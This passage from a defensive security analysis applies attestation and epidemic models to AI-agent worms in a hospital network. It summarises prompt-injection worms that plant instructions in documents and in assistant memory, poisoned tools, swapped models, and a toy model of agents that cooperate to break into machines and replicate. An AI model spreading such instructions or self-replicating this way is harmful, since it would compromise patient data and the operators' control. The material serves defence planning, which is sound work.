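An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, so a partner might want evidence about those. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes that each organisation issue certificates to its agents. An agent signs every request with its own key, and software outside the receiving agent's model checks the signature, the certificate and the request's permissions. The identity token can also list the sender's approved model and tools, with a hash of its system prompt. Each request must then include a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the receiver compares with the list.

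Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations whose agents handled student records and tried 14 attacks on five older models. Turning on every blocking check raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 percent. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request. The table shows what configuration attestation added when the identity and certificate checks were already on.

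| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hostile instructions in the agent's data | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model did its job normally, so its behaviour could not have revealed the swap. The perfect scores are limited evidence, though, because the check compared recorded settings inside a single program that no attacker controlled. In these trials, organisations also checked their own agents. Nguyen and Husain have released software that lets one organisation check another's agent, but they didn't use it to produce these results.

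ATI's reports come from the computer running the agent, and ATI can't detect false ones if that computer is compromised. The hospital could use ATI to learn that someone at a partner clinic had changed an agent's prompt, as long as the clinic's computer wasn't compromised. The intruder on the hijacked computer could report the approved settings. Combining ATI with hardware attestation would make reports harder to fake, but Nguyen and Husain haven't built that version.

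ATI also doesn't solve the problem of absorbed instructions. An agent like OpenClaw loads its memories into the system prompt, so the prompt's hash would change whenever those memories changed. The clinic could hash only the fixed part of the prompt, but an attacker could then put instructions in the rest.

### How far a node can move

These methods can move individual properties of a node from unknown to checked. Each result has a short life.

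| Property | Best available evidence | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Which software and weights the machine loaded | Hardware attestation | Until a restart or update, and not for anything the agent picks up while running |
| The seller can't read the notes | Hardware attestation and an encrypted connection | For the session, if nobody attacks the chip |
| Which model processed a reply | A fingerprint or a re-run | For that reply |
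| Which prompt and tools a partner's agent uses | A signed report from a computer that is already sound | For that request |
| Whether the model is safe | Tests of its behaviour | Only for the inputs tried |
| What the rest of the machine is doing | None of these methods | Never established |

The hospital could reasonably treat an attested server at a known cloud company as trusted for one task, such as summarising notes with a particular model. It should ask for new evidence at the start of each session, and stop using the server if someone publishes an attack on its chip. The hospital should still treat the summaries as data and keep the server away from everything else on its own network.

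The stranger's machine isn't suitable for patient notes. Fingerprints could show that he runs roughly the right model, which may be enough for translating a public leaflet, but they don't keep the notes confidential. Hardware protections might, but he has physical possession of the hardware that would have to keep him from reading the notes.

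## How a threat model should divide protection

The hospital can't afford every defence on every machine, so it should split its money according to how an attack would do harm. Some attacks spread from node to node, such as a message that each infected agent passes on. Defenders can stop these without protecting every node, because an outbreak dies out once each infected node infects fewer than one other on average. Other attacks need only one node, as when a hijacked computer breaks into the patient records, so even one unprotected node leaves the hospital exposed.

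### Harm that spreads

Let R₀ be the reproduction number when nobody has any defences. Each defence removes some of those infections:

1. Boundary defences block a share *b* of transmissions, which leaves R₀(1 − b).
2. A share *q* of nodes are trusted. If contacts are random, a share 1 − q of the remaining transmissions reach untrusted nodes and succeed as before, since the defender assumes no protection there.
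3. The rest reach trusted nodes, where operator-side defences stop a share *e* of them.
4. A trusted node that becomes infected anyway passes on less, because its defences also cut its onward transmissions by a share *t*.

Together these give the reproduction number

R = R₀(1 − b)[(1 − q) + q(1 − e)(1 − t)]

The table starts from R₀ = 4 and assumes that defences on trusted nodes do nothing to slow onward spread (t = 0).

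| Trusted nodes (q) | Infections stopped there (e) | Transmissions blocked outside (b) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 60% | 95% | 0% | 1.72 |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 60% | 0% | 42% | 2.32 |
| 60% | 95% | 42% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 95% | 0% | 0.96 |

Operator-side defences that stop 95 percent of infections reduce R to 1.72. Even perfect ones would leave it at 1.6, because the outbreak continues among the 40 percent of nodes that the defender can't protect. With R at 1.72, boundary defences have to block more than 1 − 1/1.72, or about 42 percent, of transmissions to stop the outbreak. Without operator-side defences, they would have to block more than 75 percent.

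Raising the trusted share from 60 to 80 percent brings R down to 0.96. Recruiting more operators therefore helps much more than perfecting the defences of those who already cooperate. An R just below 1 is still not very safe, because one infected node would lead to an average of 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 infections, counting itself, before the outbreak ended.

### Estimating the numbers

Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a rule of thumb from their mind virus experiments. If an infected agent passes an idea to each agent it meets with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/*p* others. This is the same *n* × *p* threshold as for network segments, with meetings in place of reachable machines. Eight meetings and a *p* of 50 percent give R₀ = 4. The defences in the second row of the table cut the average *p* to 21.5 percent, which raises the threshold from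 two meetings per agent to about 4.7, still below eight.

R₀ depends on how agents communicate as well as on the message. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread their mind viruses through posts on a copy of a social network for agents, the search method that had worked for direct messages failed. Agents trusted posts less, and other posts diluted the message. Only a version that also used a conventional malicious script had moderate success, on one model. The hospital therefore shouldn't apply an R₀ measured on direct messages to its email.

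R₀ also depends on how long nodes stay infected. Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm would spread if each agent had five contacts per cycle and operators cleaned up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. An infected agent would at first infect two to four others per cycle. Because it would stay infected for 20 cycles on average, they put R₀ at 21 to 32. Boundary defences alone would have to block 95 to 97 percent of transmissions to stop the spread. By the same formula, cleaning up half of the infected agents each cycle would lower R₀ to 1.6 to 2.4.

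An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, although Zhang and colleagues also write that it does, because an infected node may happen to infect no others. If the number of nodes each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events, an infection with R = 1.72 has about a 30 percent chance of dying out.

The 95 percent figure for *e* is probably too high if operators rely on written warnings. The strictest rules in the AgentWorm tests reduced successful attacks from 65 to 37 percent, which makes *e* about 0.43 and R about 3. Locking identity files might also reduce onward spread. If the reduction matched the rough comparison in *Mind Viruses*, *t* would be about 0.69 and R about 2. These figures come from different models and attacks, so they are only a rough guide to what the hospital might gain.

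### When contacts aren't random

The formula assumes that each transmission is equally likely to reach any node. In practice, hospitals exchange messages mostly with clinics and patients, while a hijacked television box may scan mainly for other television boxes. If untrusted nodes make 90 percent of their contacts with each other, each infected one infects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 other untrusted nodes, even when every hospital has perfect defences. Those defences would protect the hospitals but wouldn't end the outbreak.

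The amount of contact varies too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that has a private memory. The assistants never talk to each other, but their users exchange documents. An attacker plants instructions in one document, and an assistant stores them in its memory and later includes them in documents it writes. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants, in chains of up to eight.

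An assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. By the 1/p rule, an attack would have to succeed in more than 83 percent of exchanges to keep spreading at the lightest workload, but 22 percent would be enough at the heaviest. So the hospital should worry more about a clinic that sends it documents all day than about one that writes once a month.

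The main version of this attack also shows how a boundary defence can protect trusted nodes. The assistants send each new document to the attacker's server, which adds a fresh copy of the instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* acknowledges that strict limits on outgoing connections prevent this. Each assistant then has to reproduce the instructions from memory, which degrades them at every step.

A few nodes with many contacts can matter more than all the rest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied infections in which nodes recover and can catch the infection again. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which nodes recover, and let *k* be a node's number of links. If all nodes have about the same number of links, the infection persists when λ exceeds 1/(mean of k). In an uneven network, it persists when λ exceeds

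(mean of k) / (mean of k²)

Squaring the number of links gives the best-connected nodes much more weight. Suppose that 99 percent of nodes have two links and 1 percent have 200. The average is about four. If every node had four links, any infection with λ below about 0.25 would die out. In the uneven network, λ would have to be below about 0.01. The best-connected nodes are the most likely to catch the infection, and they pass it to the most others.

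Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani then made some nodes immune. In simulations of a fairly even network, immunising about 39 percent of nodes at random ended the infection. In a large network with extreme hubs, random immunisation failed unless it covered nearly every node, but immunising the best-connected 16 percent ended the infection. On a real internet map of 6,313 nodes, immunising a random quarter cut the infection by less than half, while immunising a very small share of nodes ended it when those were the best-connected.

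*q* is therefore better measured as the share of contacts that go to trusted nodes than as the share of machines. In the example with 200 links, protecting 1 percent of machines covers half of all contacts. The hospital should first protect the agent that reads the public inbox, then any server that passes documents between departments. However, the simulations assumed that defenders know which nodes are the hubs, and nobody knows this for AI agents.

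### Attackers that work together

R₀ may rise as an outbreak grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of N agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents there. In each round, a joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one, while the population loses a share μ of its members to shutdowns, expired credentials and other causes. It grows when

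κ × p(N) > μ

If agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on the population size N, so small and large populations grow or shrink at the same rate. But if agents share discoveries and divide up the work, their chance of success p(N) can rise with N. There may then be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

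Suppose success adds one new agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5) and a tenth of agents disappear each round (μ = 0.1). The population grows if its attempts succeed more than 20 percent of the time. In the model, the probability of failure falls as a power of the agents' combined work. If one agent fails 95 percent of the time and N agents fail with probability 0.95 × N^(−0.05), the critical size above which the population grows is about 31 agents.

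Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that it predicts real populations. It leaves out that a large population may be easier to detect and may run out of computers to take over, both of which would slow its growth. But the theory does show a serious problem with small tests, because a laboratory could release ten agents, see them die out and wrongly conclude that a thousand would too. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing progressively larger populations in controlled environments, and repeating this for each new generation of models. A defender who can't do this should treat any measured R₀ as an estimate only for outbreaks of about the size tested, and disconnect infected machines while there are still few of them.

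### A check against Code-Red

A conventional worm offers a way to check this arithmetic. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours by trying internet addresses at random. Two years later, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how well different defences would have contained it. They used the equation

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. Code-Red tried ten addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion, so each infected machine found a vulnerable one roughly every 20 minutes.

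This equation assumes that infected machines never recover, so each one keeps infecting others until no vulnerable machines are left. Blocking some of its traffic slows the worm but doesn't stop it. If defenders cut off each infected machine after T minutes, it infects about T/20 others first, so the reproduction number, R, falls below 1 when T is under 20. The simulations had the same threshold. When every uninfected machine blocked infected addresses within 20 minutes, the worm reached no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines in a day. With longer delays, it kept spreading. The reproduction number therefore works well when contacts are random.

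Defenders could take two hours to deploy filters that recognised the worm's content, because one signature blocks every copy. Such filters would help less against the Toronto worm, which planned a separate attack for each machine. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm looks different on every host, filtering its content does no better than blocking addresses. The AI worms in recent tests spread more slowly than Code-Red, so defenders would have more than 20 minutes to respond, but still less time than a typical organisation takes to notice an intrusion.

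The position of the filters mattered as much as their speed. Moore and colleagues simulated outbreaks with filters at the edges of customer networks or inside the largest internet providers, and reported the infection level that 95 percent of outbreaks stayed below after 24 hours. That level was over 25 percent of vulnerable machines with filters at about 75 percent of customer networks, but less than 5 percent with filters at the 40 largest providers. Large providers carry other networks' traffic, and the top ten covered 88 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

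The customer networks correspond to the trusted nodes in the formula. The worm could still spread among networks without filters, however good the customer networks' filters were. The result for large providers agrees with the work on hubs, since 40 well-placed organisations did more than thousands of ordinary ones.

Even filters at the 100 largest internet providers couldn't contain a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of paths between networks, or 98.9 percent of paths between individual machines, but the worm could still infect 18 percent of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the filters came on. The internet has changed a lot since 2001, so these percentages are out of date, but a defender who needs a very high *b* should still expect a few open paths to matter.

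Planning for the average outbreak is also risky. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but in the fastest 5 percent of outbreaks it had infected more than 80 percent.

### Harm that one node can do alone

Now suppose that each of *n* untrusted nodes has a probability *s* of doing some serious harm within a year, such as stealing a hospital's records. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

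1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63 percent. Nobody has measured *s*, so the figure only illustrates how a small risk from each node becomes a large one overall.

Protecting trusted nodes doesn't lower the risk from untrusted ones. Suppose there are also 1,500 trusted nodes, which keeps the trusted share at 60 percent, and each has a 0.0001 chance of causing the same harm. The chance that at least one node causes it rises to 68 percent. Perfect defences on all 1,500 would only bring that back to 63 percent, the risk from the untrusted nodes alone.

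| Change | Chance of at least one success by an untrusted node |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Perfect defences on every trusted node | 63% |
| Half as many untrusted nodes | 39% |
| Boundary defences that stop 90% of attempts that would have succeeded | 10% |
| Boundary defences that stop 99% of them | 1% |

A defence helps only if it reduces *s* or *n*. Patches, segmentation and narrow credentials on the hospital's network reduce *s*. Filtering dangerous subjects out of a model's training data might also reduce *s* a little, for attackers who don't bother to restore that knowledge. Disconnecting hijacked machines reduces *n*.

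The hospital can do nothing about an operator who only reads dangerous instructions on his own screen. The first chance to stop him may come when he tries to buy materials, so the companies that sell them should be responsible for that defence.

The two kinds of harm are connected, because an outbreak creates more hostile nodes. If a worm raised the number of hostile nodes (*n*) from 1,000 to 5,000, the chance of at least one success would be over 99 percent. Operator-side defences therefore help indirectly when they keep trusted nodes from becoming hostile.

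The answer also depends on the assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently. If every node tried the same attack and it worked either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any harm would be only 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 attacks would succeed together. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Hospitals that share the same software should plan for a case between the two. Backups and limits on the number of records in one session reduce the damage from each successful attack.

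### Who pays

The people who pay for a defence are often not the ones it protects. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms invest enough in protection when their risk depends on what other firms do. They found that when firms are identical, a wide range of costs and risks leads to two stable outcomes: either everyone invests or no one does. In some situations, a firm's incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

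In a simple example, 21 clinics exchange messages. Each has a 10 percent chance a year of a direct break-in, which would cost it $1 million. Protection costs $60,000 and prevents direct break-ins, but not an infection that arrives from another clinic. Each unprotected clinic has a 5 percent chance of infecting any given neighbour, and a second infection in the same year adds no loss.

If the other 20 clinics are all protected, protection saves a clinic 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000, so it pays. If none of them are, the clinic has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of escaping infection from its neighbours. Protection then saves it only about $36,000, because it would probably suffer the loss anyway. As a result, all the clinics end up unprotected, even though each is acting sensibly.

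*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ from one another and names computer networks as one application. It also gives conditions for tipping, where a change by some firms leads the others to follow. In the example, someone would have to pay for protection at 11 clinics to tip the rest, since ten would fall just short. Each of the other ten clinics would then have only nine unprotected neighbours, which would make protection worth about $63,000 to each of them, so they would buy it themselves.

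Hostile operators won't protect their machines, whatever their neighbours do. But boundary defences can make protection worthwhile for honest operators by reducing the chance that their neighbours infect them. If these defences halve the chance of infection from each neighbour, from 5 to 2.5 percent, protection is worth just over $60,000 to a clinic with 20 unprotected neighbours, which is enough to cover the cost of protection. The hospital should therefore expect good boundary defences to encourage its partners to protect themselves.

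The hospital has a good reason to pay for defences that protect its own agent from infection. It has less reason to pay for defences that only stop an infected agent from infecting others, since its partners get the benefit. Contracts between the hospital and its clinics could require both kinds. An internet provider has a similar problem, because it pays for quarantine and handles the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. Unless a regulator requires quarantine or someone else pays for it, providers will probably do too little.

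### Objections from both sides

Defences at the boundary work against every node, but the hospital also needs defences on its trusted nodes because those nodes hold credentials. The hospital's agent may open patient records and send letters. If an attacker uses an email to trick it into sending one patient's details to the wrong person, network monitoring would show only an approved agent opening a record and using the mail server. Narrow credentials would limit the loss to one record, but preventing it requires defences where the agent reads the email.

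The boundary also depends on trusted machines such as firewalls, which have administrators too. A hospital that neglected operator-side defences would neglect them on its firewall as well.

The opposite argument is that most open-weight models probably run at organisations with cooperative administrators, so the money should go to those organisations. Nobody has counted, but the argument could be right about harm that spreads. If R₀ is 4 and contacts are random, R falls below 1 without any boundary defences when well-defended trusted nodes make up at least 80 percent of the total. At 60 percent, R stays above 1 even if the trusted nodes are perfectly defended. A large trusted majority gives little protection against harm that one node can do alone, because a thousand hostile nodes have the same 63 percent chance of success whether they are 40 percent of all nodes or 1 percent.

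### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital could divide its protection like this:

1. List what it wants to protect, and for each item decide whether the harm could spread, whether one node could do it alone, or both.
2. List the nodes that could reach each item. Record what the hospital has checked about each node and when, and treat anything it hasn't checked as unknown.
3. Write down who can switch off each defence. If the attacker could be that person, count the defence as zero against him.
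4. For harm that spreads, estimate R₀, *q*, *e* and *t*, using the share of contacts for *q* and pessimistic values for the rest. The boundary defences have to block more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions, where R is the value without them.
5. For harm that one node can do alone, ignore operator-side defences on other nodes. Spend on whatever makes an attack less likely to succeed or limits the damage when it does.
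6. Check who pays for each defence and whether they benefit from it. If they don't, put the duty in a contract or assume that the defence will be weak.
7. Repeat the exercise when a password leaks, a model or tool changes, or a new partner connects.

The first table applies the procedure to the three example nodes.

| Node | What is at risk | Starting status | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
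| Hospital's server | Patient records, the agent's credentials and the accuracy of letters | Trusted for the properties the hospital has checked | A stolen password, a failed hash check or an unexplained outgoing connection would make it untrusted |
| Stranger's GPU | Any text the hospital sends, and any decision based on the replies | Untrusted | Attestation from a machine in a known data centre could make a replacement trusted for one task, but not the machine in his spare room |
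| Hijacked computer | Anything it can reach, including the agent's inbox and other people's machines | Untrusted | Its owner would have to regain control, reinstall the software from a clean source, replace every password and let the defender check the result |

The second table shows how much the hospital should rely on each defence against whoever might attack through the node. On the hospital's own server, the attacker is an outsider who doesn't have the administrator's password. If he gets the password, every operator-side defence in that column also drops to zero.

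| Defence | Who can switch it off | Hospital's server | Stranger's GPU | Hijacked computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anyone who can alter the weights | One layer, against openly harmful requests | Zero | Zero |
| Warnings, filters and monitors on the node | The node's administrator | Count, but may share weaknesses | Zero | Zero |
| Sealed files, sandbox and restricted permissions | The node's administrator | Count | Zero | Zero |
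| Fingerprint checks on replies | The hospital, or a seller who stops supplying fingerprints | Not needed | Count as evidence of which model processed the text | Zero |
| Keeping patient notes off the node | The hospital | Not possible, since the agent needs them | Counts, and protects confidentiality better than any promise from the seller | Counts, if the hospital's access controls hold |
| Accepting only checked fields | The administrator of the program that checks them | Counts for incoming messages | Counts, but can't catch a plausible false answer | Counts, with the same weakness |
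| Patches and segmentation on the hospital's network | The hospital's system and network administrators | Count | Count if the seller attacks the network | Count |
| Limits on the node's outgoing traffic | The administrator of the network it uses | Count | Zero, unless his provider imposes them | Zero, unless its provider imposes them |
| Quarantine | The internet provider | A last resort, since it also cuts off patients | Counts only after somebody detects an attack | Counts only after somebody detects the infection |
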